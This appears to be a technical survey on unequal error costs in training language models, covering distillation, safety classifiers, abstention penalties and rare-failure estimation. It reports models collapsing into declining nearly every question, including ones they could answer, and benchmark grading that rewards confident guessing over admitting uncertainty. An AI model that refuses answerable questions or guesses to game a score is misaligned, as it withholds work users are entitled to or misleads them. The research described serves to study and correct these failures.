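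When errors have unequal costs, it matters which outputs the student gains or loses. Forward KL can spread the student's probability onto harmful answers that the teacher almost never gives. Reverse KL tends to remove rare answers, which helps if those answers are dangerous but does harm if they are warnings or requests for clarification. Entropy doesn't measure which answers were added or removed, so low diversity is not evidence of caution.

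The direction of the KL divergence can also affect later training. In one of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, a student distilled with reverse KL fell from about 45% to about 36% accuracy during reinforcement learning, while one distilled with forward KL rose from about 40% to 45%. They attribute this to the reverse-KL student's low entropy, which left it fewer alternatives to explore. A student that rarely gives cautious answers might likewise produce too few of them for later safety training to reward, though Zhao and colleagues tested only mathematics.

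### Errors inherited from the teacher

Distillation can make a student's mistakes more like its teacher's even while the student becomes more accurate. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained students with the objective

(1 − α) × log loss on the correct label + α × KL from the teacher.

In the main experiments, the students had the same architecture and starting weights as the teacher. The researchers used two kinds of controls, models trained without a teacher on the same data in a different order and models trained with a "teacher" that gave every class the same probability. They measured how much more often the students agreed with the teacher than the controls did, separately for inputs the teacher got right and wrong.

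The difference was largest in a small language model that predicts the next character of Shakespeare's text. Agreement with the teacher rose by up to about 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong and by just over 2 points where it was right. The pattern became stronger with larger α, and larger students inherited more errors. The pattern also appeared in image and audio models, but it was weak or absent when the teacher fitted its training data almost perfectly.

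The teacher's test accuracy did not reliably indicate the risk that a student would copy its errors. On one image dataset, varying the training images raised the teacher's test accuracy from 61% to 64%, but it also raised the student's extra agreement with the teacher's wrong answers from about 0.2 to 12 percentage points. The more accurate teacher no longer fitted its training data exactly, so its probabilities contained more errors for a student to learn.

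Part of the asymmetry arises because two accurate models already tend to agree when the teacher is right, since there is only one right answer, so distillation has less room to increase agreement there. The character-level students were slightly more accurate overall than the controls, but their errors were more often the same as the teacher's.

Shared errors matter most when a developer uses the student as a check on the teacher. As with several networks trained in the same way, the student adds little safety if it misses the same hazards as the teacher. A developer who has correct labels for the cases where copying an error would do the most harm can use a smaller α on those cases, so that the labels outweigh the teacher.

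### Small safety classifiers

Safety classifiers, which block harmful prompts before a language model answers, are a natural use for distillation because they run on every request and so must use little compute. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3 8B to label about 97,000 prompts for seven kinds of harm. They trained much smaller models on these labels and tested them on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts with labels from other sources.

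| Model | Parameters | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 26.4% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B (student) | 0.5 billion | 29.2% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT (student) | 66 million | 22.9% | 10.3% |

DistilBERT missed fewer harmful prompts than its teacher but blocked more than twice as many harmless ones. If 1% of requests are harmful, the Qwen student has the lowest expected cost when a miss is less than about 35 times as bad as a false alarm. The teacher has the lowest expected cost between about 35 and 156 times, and DistilBERT does above that. These figures apply to a decision threshold of 0.5, and using a different threshold for each model could change the order.

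The students' training loss gave extra weight to examples of each kind of harm, equal to

√(examples without that harm / examples with it), up to a maximum of 12.

Self-harm was the rarest category, with about 1,300 examples, so its weight was roughly 8. This formula depends on how rare a category is, not on how much harm a miss would cause. A developer who wants the weights to reflect severity would have to multiply each one by a separate severity factor for its category.

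When da Cruz Filho and colleagues trained a network of about 4 million parameters without the cost weights, the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 48.7% to 26.0%, and the share of harmless prompts it blocked fell from 16.7% to 9.0%. The weights changed this small network's behaviour, but their effect can disappear in very large networks. The comparison used one random seed and the same threshold for both versions, so it doesn't show whether lowering the unweighted model's threshold would have worked equally well.

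The researchers also corrected some of the teacher's known errors before training. The teacher often failed to flag personal information, so they added that label to 1,711 prompts known to contain it. They also overrode or removed "safe" labels on prompts from two collections of deliberately harmful requests. These corrections made little measurable difference to the small network, perhaps because they affected so few examples.

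The teacher and its students were weak on the same categories, particularly harmful advice and non-violent crime. da Cruz Filho and colleagues suspect the category definitions are the cause, since models of very different sizes struggled with the same categories. But the students learned from the teacher's labels, so they could also have inherited its errors. Training one student on human labels for those categories would help distinguish the two explanations.

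## Penalising wrong answers more than declining to answer

A language model can answer a question correctly, answer it wrongly or abstain, meaning it declines to answer. Abstaining wastes the user's time if the model could have answered correctly, but a wrong answer that the user believes usually does more harm. An imitator that can query the expert instead of acting faces the same tradeoff. C. K. Chow analysed this tradeoff in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) for systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it.

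Suppose a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −k. If the model's answer is right with probability p, the expected score of answering is

p − k(1 − p) = (1 + k)p − k.

This is positive only when p > k/(1 + k), so the model should answer above that confidence and decline below it:

- k = 1: answer above 50%
- k = 3: answer above 75%
- k = 9: answer above 90%

Here k is the cost ratio, and a needless refusal is the less serious error. Under the same rule, the model should answer when its probability of being wrong is below 1/(1 + k), which is the alarm threshold from the two-action case. The penalty affects the decision only because the model can decline. If it had to answer every question, its best choice would be the most probable answer, regardless of k.

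### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so k is 0 and any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that declining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. For example, a guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, which is better than the certain 0 for "I don't know".

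Kalai and colleagues trace language models' factual errors to the first stage of training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the resulting model to invent at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to decline those questions, but developers judge that training by benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining. On those nine, a model that admits uncertainty therefore ranks below an otherwise identical one that always guesses.

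"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes giving a confidence target t with each test question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The paper's examples pair targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 with penalties of 1, 2 and 9, but the formula gives a penalty of 3 for the 0.75 target. With a penalty of 2, answering raises the expected score whenever confidence is above about 0.67, so a model that was 70% confident would gain by answering even though the instructions told it to decline.

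Kalai and colleagues think it is impractical to set a penalty that matches real harm, because harm differs between applications and users. No single model can be best for everyone when the penalty is unstated, but one model could adapt to each user if the penalty is stated. The scheme still gives every wrong answer to a question the same penalty, so a drug dose that is slightly too high is penalised as much as a lethal one.

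Stating the penalty had little effect on models that had not been trained to use it. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 with stated penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model declined to answer at any penalty, and between 6% and 36% of the answers were wrong. At a penalty of 100, even a 6% error rate gives an average score of about −5, while declining every question gives 0. The penalty had more effect on harder science questions, of which GPT-4o declined 5% with no stated penalty and 21% at a penalty of 100.

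### Training with a fixed penalty

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the penalty in reinforcement learning, with k = 1. They used GRPO, a common method that samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For comparison, they also trained models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including declining.

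They trained on one set of factual questions and tested on four. The table gives average percentages of right answers, wrong answers and refusals, in that order.

| Model | Before training | Two-way reward | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with retrieved documents | 38 / 54 / 8 | 52 / 48 / 0 | 44 / 19 / 37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, without documents | 23 / 61 / 16 | 29 / 71 / 1 | 19 / 13 / 69 |

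The two-way reward gave the most right answers and almost eliminated declining. In the Llama row, TruthRL gave about 8 points fewer right answers but 29 points fewer wrong ones, so it is the better model whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.27 times the value of a right one. The trade-off was less favourable for Qwen, which answered fewer than a third of the questions after training.

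Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding or penalising declining, and concluded that a neutral reward of 0 works best. That conclusion depends on their score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones (k = 1 again). With Llama and retrieved documents, a reward of 0 for declining gave 56.6% right and 19.4% wrong on the main test set, while a reward of 0.5 gave 50.5% right and 15.8% wrong. If k is above about 1.7, the reward of 0.5 gives the higher score.

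Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty for wrong answers in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model answered every puzzle and was wrong about 15% of the time. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, wrong answers fell below 2% of puzzles, and the models declined 5 to 10% of easy puzzles and 60 to 95% of hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model declined every puzzle.

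The model trained with a penalty of 10 nearly did the same. Around step 80 of 312, it was declining 97% of easy puzzles. By step 300 it declined only 10% of them, while still declining over 95% of hard ones. A developer who had stopped at step 80 would have concluded that the penalty was unusable. The penalty-20 run might also have recovered if training had continued past step 312.

The method also worked on competition mathematics, with the larger Qwen3.5-4B and 2,538 test problems.

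| Penalty in training | Confidence needed | Right | Declined | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half the wrong answers and reduced right answers by less than 1 point, although about a quarter of the drop in wrong answers came from fewer badly formatted answers, which count as wrong. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 reduced wrong answers by 2.5 points and right answers by 19, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 7.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

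A training penalty that suits one use can be a bad choice for another. On the puzzles, the model trained without a penalty scored 0.84 per question when errors cost nothing, but −2.36 when each error cost 20. The model trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56 at that cost. On the mathematics problems, the best training penalty did not always match the cost of an error in use. By the averages in the table, the model trained with a penalty of 1 scored highest when errors cost 1, 2 or 5. A developer should therefore train at several penalties and compare the results at the real cost ratio, instead of assuming that the matching penalty is best.

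Querying again after a refusal can also undo the caution. When Mohamadi and colleagues asked the penalty-1 puzzle model again after each refusal, up to 64 times, right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, but other non-refusal outcomes, mostly wrong answers, rose from about 3% to 7%. On the mathematics problems, they started with the most cautious model and passed each refused problem to the next, ending with the model trained without a penalty. This took an average of 1.6 queries per problem and gave 90% right answers and 10% wrong ones, nearly as many wrong answers as the last model gives alone.

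### One model for many stated targets

Training a separate model for every cost ratio is expensive, so several groups have tried to train one model to follow any target stated in the prompt. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B a random target with each training question and set the penalty for mistakes to match. The model learned to decline more often, but it declined about equally often at every target, even at a target of 0, where wrong answers had no penalty.

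He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a reason in how GRPO scales scores. It subtracts the group's average from each response's score, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model gives eight responses to a question, two of them wrong and six of them refusals. Each wrong answer scores −1 with a confidence target of 0.5 and −9 with a target of 0.9. After scaling, each wrong answer gets −1.73 and each refusal 0.58 in both cases, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect the update. It has some effect only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and such groups were rare.

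Their method, RLEC, makes three changes:

1. It subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the example, a wrong answer now gets −0.75 at a target of 0.5 and −6.75 at a target of 0.9.
2. It multiplies all the scores for a question by (1 − t)^b, so that questions with high targets don't dominate training. At a target of 0.9 with b = 1, a right answer scores 0.1 and a wrong one −0.9. The ratio is still 9, so the best decision is the same.
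3. It raises b gradually from 0 to 1. With b fixed at 0, the share of refusals fluctuated sharply during training, and with b fixed at 1, the model never learned to tell the targets apart.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions, then tested them on eight benchmarks. As the stated target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the smaller model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy when answering rose from about 68% to 81%. With a target of 0, the smaller model got 57.4% of all questions right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained in the ordinary way.

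An accuracy of 81% is still below the 90% target set in the prompt, and the shortfall varied widely between benchmarks. The smaller model met every target on two of the three mathematics benchmarks. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, even the larger model fell short by an average of 37 percentage points, about as much as a model with 9% accuracy at every target would. The larger model declined more of these questions than an ordinarily trained model did, but it would have scored better by declining them all.

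Dividing by the standard deviation can't be the only obstacle. Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model on stated penalties from 0 to 10, using a version of GRPO that omits the division. The model's refusal rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models. They didn't scale down the high penalties as RLEC does, and they used far fewer training questions, so either difference could explain the weaker response.

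### A threshold on a separate confidence signal

The other way to serve many users is to let the model answer every question, estimate the probability that each answer is right, and withhold any answer whose probability is below k/(1 + k). This separates prediction from decision, as recommended earlier for alarms.

Wu and colleagues derive a training reward for such estimates from the abstention rule. They imagine scoring the model at every possible target, withholding the answer whenever its stated confidence c is below the target, and averaging the scores. If all targets are equally likely, a right answer earns 2c − c² and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is 2pc − c², which is highest at c = p. A developer who doesn't know the users' cost ratios therefore has good reason to train for calibrated confidence.

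Mohamadi and colleagues compared their separately trained models with one trained with RLCR to report its confidence, on the same mathematics problems. At a penalty of 1, thresholding the reported confidence gave 87.3% right answers and 7.4% wrong ones, close to the 87.6% and 6.3% of the model trained at that penalty. At a penalty of 10, both approaches were wrong on just under 3% of problems, but thresholding was right on only 42.7%, compared with 62.9% for the model trained at that penalty.

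Coarse confidence values probably caused part of that loss. Raising the threshold from 0.67 to 0.83 hardly changed the share of refusals, but raising it further to 0.91 increased that share from 13% to 55%. He and colleagues found that their own RLCR model stated confidence to only one decimal place, so a strict threshold had no values between 0.9 and 1 to separate. In their tests, thresholding scored better overall than RLEC at 4 billion parameters but worse at 30 billion.

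The confidence estimate can also come from a separate model. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) left Qwen3-14B's answers unchanged and trained a selector, an adapted copy of the same model, to predict whether each answer was right. The table shows results on 2,000 trivia questions, averaged over targets of 0.65 and 0.85. Coverage is the share of questions answered.

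| Method | Coverage | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target stated in the prompt, no training | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Best version trained to decline | 27.6% | 22.1% |
| Model's own confidence, calibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Separate selector | 30.9% | 14.5% |

The selector answered more questions than the calibrated confidence filter and made fewer errors. The comparison with direct training is less fair, because the selector learned from 2,000 questions and the directly trained versions from 504.

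On a second set of questions, the selector's probabilities were too high. With a target of 0.85, at most 15% of its answers should have been wrong, but 34% were, and it scored lower on average than it would have by declining every question. Strict grading explains some of this, since the automatic check rejected answers that a human reviewer accepted. Correcting the reviewed cases brought the score close to zero but not above it. Terven and colleagues had calibrated the selector only on trivia, so a developer would need to recalibrate it for each new kind of question.

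No confidence threshold can catch errors that a model makes with full confidence. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) taught six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to decline when they gave their own answer a low probability, without labels of right and wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of answers that were wrong fell from 44.5% to 16.4% at 38% coverage (the share of questions answered), and training with labels did about as well. But they report that 36% of all questions got a wrong answer with confidence too high to flag. That figure must come from a setting with much higher coverage, because no more than about 7% of all questions got a wrong answer at the coverages in their main comparison. Lowering coverage withholds more of these errors, but it also withholds many right answers.

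For a single use where the relative harm of a wrong answer and of declining to answer is known and stable, a model trained at a fixed penalty has the best evidence, particularly when errors are very harmful. A threshold is better when the relative harm differs between users or may change. A stated target is equally flexible and needs no extra components, but the evidence that it works comes from one method on two models, and a user can't easily tell whether the model is meeting the target.

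### When training ends in declining everything

A penalty can teach a model to decline even the questions it would get right. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how. If a model answers a question with probability a, the gradient that would make it answer more or less often is

a(1 − a) × (expected score of answering).

The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. If the training questions are so hard that answering all of them loses points on average, the early updates favour declining. Because all questions share the same parameters, the model also starts declining the easy ones. Once it rarely answers, it hardly ever earns the reward that would reinforce answering.

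Developers often add a KL penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour, but the gradient of that penalty contains the same factor, so it shrinks at the same time. The average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a training mixture they had made hard enough to trigger it. They tracked 500 test questions that the model got right 94 to 97% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to below 0.01. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard training questions, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the collapse lasted about 6,000 steps before the model began answering again.

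The Reinforced Hesitation results fit this account. The puzzle model trained without a penalty got about 84% right. At that accuracy, answering every question roughly breaks even with a penalty of 5, where the break-even accuracy is 83%, and loses points with penalties of 10 and 20, where it is 91% and 95%. The temporary collapse happened at 10 and the lasting one at 20. The fit is rough because accuracy was lower early in training.

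Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a reward that gives a fixed amount for a safe response, such as declining, and a larger amount for a right answer. Across logic, code and school mathematics, no run collapsed into safe responses when attempting an answer earned more on average than the safe response at the start of training. Runs that started slightly below that point sometimes avoided collapse too, because the model's accuracy improved before it stopped attempting answers. On the logic task, starting with a high reward for right answers and then cutting it kept the model attempting at least 67% of the relevant problems. With the lower reward throughout, that share fell to 4–15% and had recovered only to 20–47% after 160 steps. A developer could similarly start with a small penalty for wrong answers and raise it as accuracy improves.

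Che and colleagues instead recommend training the model without the option to decline. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the system applies a confidence threshold only after training, when the model is in use. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised coverage from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%.

A model rewarded only for calibration can earn a perfect score by giving a useless answer and reporting zero confidence in it, so Che and colleagues add a reward for right answers that outweighs the calibration term. A similar problem may have occurred in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). Qwen3-4B declined 3% of mathematics questions before training, 99.9% after training with a log-loss reward for confidence, and 98.8% after training with a Brier reward. With a different confidence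 reward, it declined only 0.6%.

Teaching refusals by example can fail in the same way. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to say "I don't know" to factual questions it had never answered correctly in 256 attempts. On school mathematics, where the original model got 83% of problems right, the fine-tuned model declined 91% and got 2% right.

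## Checking that cost weights changed the model

A developer can put the right cost ratio into a training loss and still get a model that behaves as if the ratio were 1. Byrd and Lipton showed this experimentally in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019).

In one experiment, networks learned to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. The ratio of the two class weights ranged from 1:256 to 256:1, and training lasted 1,000 epochs (passes through the data). Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that a network labelled as dogs, but by the end there was no clear relationship.

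The models also mostly agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 models trained with different cost weights gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks trained with the same cost weights but different random starting points. Each model in the first group was a majority vote of nine networks, which slightly favours higher agreement in that group, but the cost weights clearly made little difference.

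The result was the same for text. Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, its test predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas people usually fine-tune BERT for 3 or 4 epochs.

In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, Vo (2025) repeated the image experiment with weights from 1:128 to 128:1. By about epoch 230, the networks at every weighting labelled half the test images as dogs, which was the true share.

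### Why the effect fades

The margin m of a training example is how far its score lies on the correct side of zero. When m is large, log loss is approximately e^(−m). A weight w changes this to

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w)),

so a weight of 99 has the same effect as reducing the margin by 4.6. If a network classifies every training example correctly, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up its scores. The margins then grow without limit, and a fixed difference of 4.6 matters less and less.

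Suppose the training data contain one hazard at x = 1 and one harmless case at x = −1. The model's score is ax + b, and the alarm goes off when the score is positive, which happens when x is above −b/a. The hazard has a weight of 99. Training starts with a and b at zero and uses gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01.

| Training steps | Slope a | Offset b | Alarm goes off above x = |
|---|---|---|---|
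| 500 | 4.5 | 2.4 | −0.52 |
| 5,000 | 6.9 | 2.3 | −0.34 |
| 50,000 | 9.2 | 2.3 | −0.25 |
| 5,000,000 | 13.8 | 2.3 | −0.17 |

The offset converges to half of ln 99 while the slope keeps growing, so the boundary moves towards zero, where an unweighted model would put it from the start. The boundary moves slowly because the slope grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that if a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the boundary that is as far as possible from the nearest examples, whatever the weights, as long as they stay between fixed positive limits. The weights affect only how quickly it gets there, and larger weights on the examples nearest the boundary can speed it up. They also prove a similar result about the margin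 for neural networks, under conditions that include having no bias terms.

If the classes overlap, a linear model has to make some errors, and the weights have a lasting effect on which ones it makes. In a large network, that effect can disappear even when the classes overlap. When Byrd and Lipton deliberately mislabelled 5% of the training images, the network could still fit every label, and the weights made little difference.

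The early effect is useful when the costly cases are also rare. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to distinguish the common digits by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, distinguishing rare classes takes about √R times as long as distinguishing common ones, where R is the ratio of their sizes. Suitable weights remove most of this delay but don't change the final model.

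### Short fine-tuning runs on text

Fine-tuning a language model often ends while the cost weights still have an effect. Text also has a kind of noise that cat and dog photographs mostly lack. Many different words can follow the same passage, so a model can't give every observed next token a probability near 1 unless it memorises the training text. These are good reasons to expect cost weights to work better in a short run on varied text than in Byrd and Lipton's long runs, but repeating a small dataset for many epochs would weaken both.

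Recent results support the expectation that weights matter in ordinary fine-tuning:

- *What Do LLMs Know About Alzheimer's Disease?* (2026) fine-tuned language models to detect the disease. Class weights raised the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of positive results that are correct, from 0.73 to 0.83 on one dataset and from 0.46 to 0.63 on another.
- *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) found that the unit of weighting matters. With weights on whole training examples, Gemma 2 2B learned school mathematics much better than with weights on individual tokens.
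- *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (2025) compared two ways of weighting tokens when making a model forget information. Emphasising the most important tokens removed the information more completely, while reducing the weight on tokens the model had already forgotten did less damage to its other knowledge.

None of this shows that a weight of 99 produces the decisions that suit a cost ratio of 99. A different decision threshold might also have produced the F1 gains, for example.

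*PriFT* (2026) found that weights computed from the model's own predictions drift rapidly at the start of fine-tuning and create a self-reinforcing bias. Computing them from a frozen copy worked well only if the copy was the original pretrained model. Fine-tuning the copy on even 2,000 examples made it considerably less useful. If a developer multiplies a severity weight by a weight based on the model's current predictions, the cost ratio could therefore change during training.

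The most direct check is to train several models with the intended ratio and several with a ratio of 1, using different random seeds. The developer can then measure the costly error rate on new data at regular intervals. If the two groups differ no more than models within each group do, the weights have no measurable effect. If the groups differ at first and then converge, the effect is fading.

### Making the effect last

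**Stopping early** preserves some of the effect, but the effective cost ratio then depends on when training stops. In the example above, the same weight puts the boundary at −0.52 after 500 steps and −0.34 after 5,000. A developer should choose the stopping time that minimizes the total cost of errors on validation data, and choose again after changing the learning rate or the amount of data.

**L2 regularisation** adds a penalty for large parameters, which stops the scores from growing without limit. It restored some of the weights' effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. But the result depends on the penalty's strength. In the two-point example, adding 0.005 × (a² + b²) to the loss puts the final boundary at −0.33, while a penalty a hundred times weaker puts it at −0.21. Byrd and Lipton ask how to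 choose a penalty that gives the intended weighting. Vo found that L2 regularisation helped only when the training classes were the same size. With unequal classes, neither the weights nor the penalty corrected the imbalance.

Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also seemed to preserve some of the weights' effect. A residual network (a deeper image classifier) still showed the effect after 1,000 epochs with batch normalisation, but the effect faded as usual without it. Byrd and Lipton couldn't explain why, so relying on batch normalisation for this would be unwise.

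Removing examples of the less costly class did change the final predictions in their experiments. Duplicating costly examples instead has the same effect as weighting them, whereas removing examples can change which ones lie nearest the boundary. But removal discards data, as in the earlier medical simulations.

**Retraining only the last layer** on new data is another way to keep weights effective, because a single layer often can't separate all the examples. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, found that weighting gave lower error than removing examples in this setting, especially with little data. Their theory also shows that the weight may need to be larger than expected. For bell-curve data and squared loss, the weight on the rare class that equalises the two error rates is

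r + (r − 1) × δ/(2π − δ),

where π is the share of rare examples, r is the ratio of common to rare examples, and δ is the number of input features divided by the number of training examples. With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, r is 4 but the correct weight is 7. If δ is at least 2π, no finite weight equalises the errors. A developer who wants to minimise cost has a different target, but should still tune the weight on new data instead of assuming that it equals the cost ratio.

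Requiring a larger margin on costly cases can move the boundary permanently. One way to do this is to divide the margin by a constant k inside the loss, so that training has to make the hazard's margin k times as large to reach the same loss. In the two-point example, the boundary then approaches −(k − 1)/(k + 1), or −0.5 when k is 3. Stromberg and colleagues cite earlier work in which losses of this kind succeeded where ordinary weights failed. But k is not a cost ratio, so the developer has to choose it by trying values on validation data. Subtracting a constant from the margin does not move the boundary permanently, because it is equivalent to a weight.

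Shifting the decision threshold after training avoids the problem of weights whose effect fades, provided the model's outputs still distinguish the risky cases. The right threshold depends on how long training lasted. In an unweighted version of the example, putting the boundary at −0.5 requires an alarm threshold of about 25% after 500 steps but 0.3% after 5 million. After long training, a network's probabilities can be so close to 0 or 1 that 1/(1 + r), the threshold for a cost ratio of r, is badly wrong unless the probabilities are recalibrated on new data. A shifted threshold is the easiest remedy to check, but it requires a step that can act on the model's output before that output takes effect.

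### How much a clean test proves

Even if the weights clearly changed the model's behaviour, the rarest and most harmful errors may be as common as before. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still give a clean test at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

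If 10,000 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a system that handles a million similar requests a day would fail about 300 times a day.

The bound also holds only if the trials resemble real use and the test detects every failure. If an automatic judge misses half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the 10,000 trials consist of 100 prompts run 100 times each, they provide strong evidence about those prompts but much weaker evidence about others. The share of all prompts that regularly cause failures could still be around 3%.

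Showing that training reduced a rare error takes even more trials. A developer needs about 470,000 trials of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 at the usual 5% significance level.

Targeted tests reduce this number by concentrating on situations where the costly error is possible. Suppose 1 in 1,000 requests is dangerous, and a model handles 3,000 dangerous test requests without a failure. Its failure rate on such requests is then below 1 in 1,000, which is 1 in a million over all requests. Random testing would need about 3 million trials for the same bound. The targeted bound holds only if the test requests represent the dangerous requests that real users make, and it doesn't cover failures on requests that nobody thought were dangerous.

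Running both models on the same cases makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the unweighted model alone fails on 30 cases and the weighted model alone fails on 10. If the two models were equally likely to fail, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time.

If the model samples its text at random, the check also needs more than one answer per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. The most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of requests with both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, at least one was harmful for 74% of requests with Llama and 64% with Qwen.

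A small error rate in the automatic judge could inflate these figures. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe answers, a perfectly safe model would appear to give a harmful answer to about 63% of requests. Olmo-3-7B reached only 18%, so the judge's error rate on Olmo's answers must have been lower, but it could have been higher on another model's.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

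Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, which needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They drew answers from an altered version of the model that produced harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method could estimate a failure rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, in which ordinary sampling would usually find no failures. The estimate will tend to be too low, however, if the real model fails in ways that the altered version rarely does. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could change the failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for another.

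In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri measured failure rates in a series of models between a less safe version and the real one, then extrapolated the trend to the real one. On Qwen 3 4B, their method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling to identify which prompts would produce a harmful answer at least once in 100,000 runs. This tested how well the method sorts prompts, which is easier than estimating each prompt's failure rate accurately. The method also needs a less safe version of the model, and the trend may not hold for other models or behaviours.

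The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI alignment theory, works on even rarer events. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often small language models would choose a particular token, including at probabilities near 1 in a billion. Some of their methods search for inputs that produce the token, while others extrapolate from the model's internal activations.

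Errors in these estimates have unequal costs too, because underestimating a risk can be worse than overestimating it. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, introduce a score with an adjustable penalty for each direction. One existing score in the same family, the Itakura–Saito loss, is

q/p + ln(p/q) − 1,

where q is the true probability and p is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, so the underestimate costs almost five times as much. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, which Parulekar and Liu's version makes finite. Their own estimation method often did best when the penalties were roughly equal, but one of Wu and Hilton's methods could beat it when underestimates cost much more, because that method tended to overestimate.

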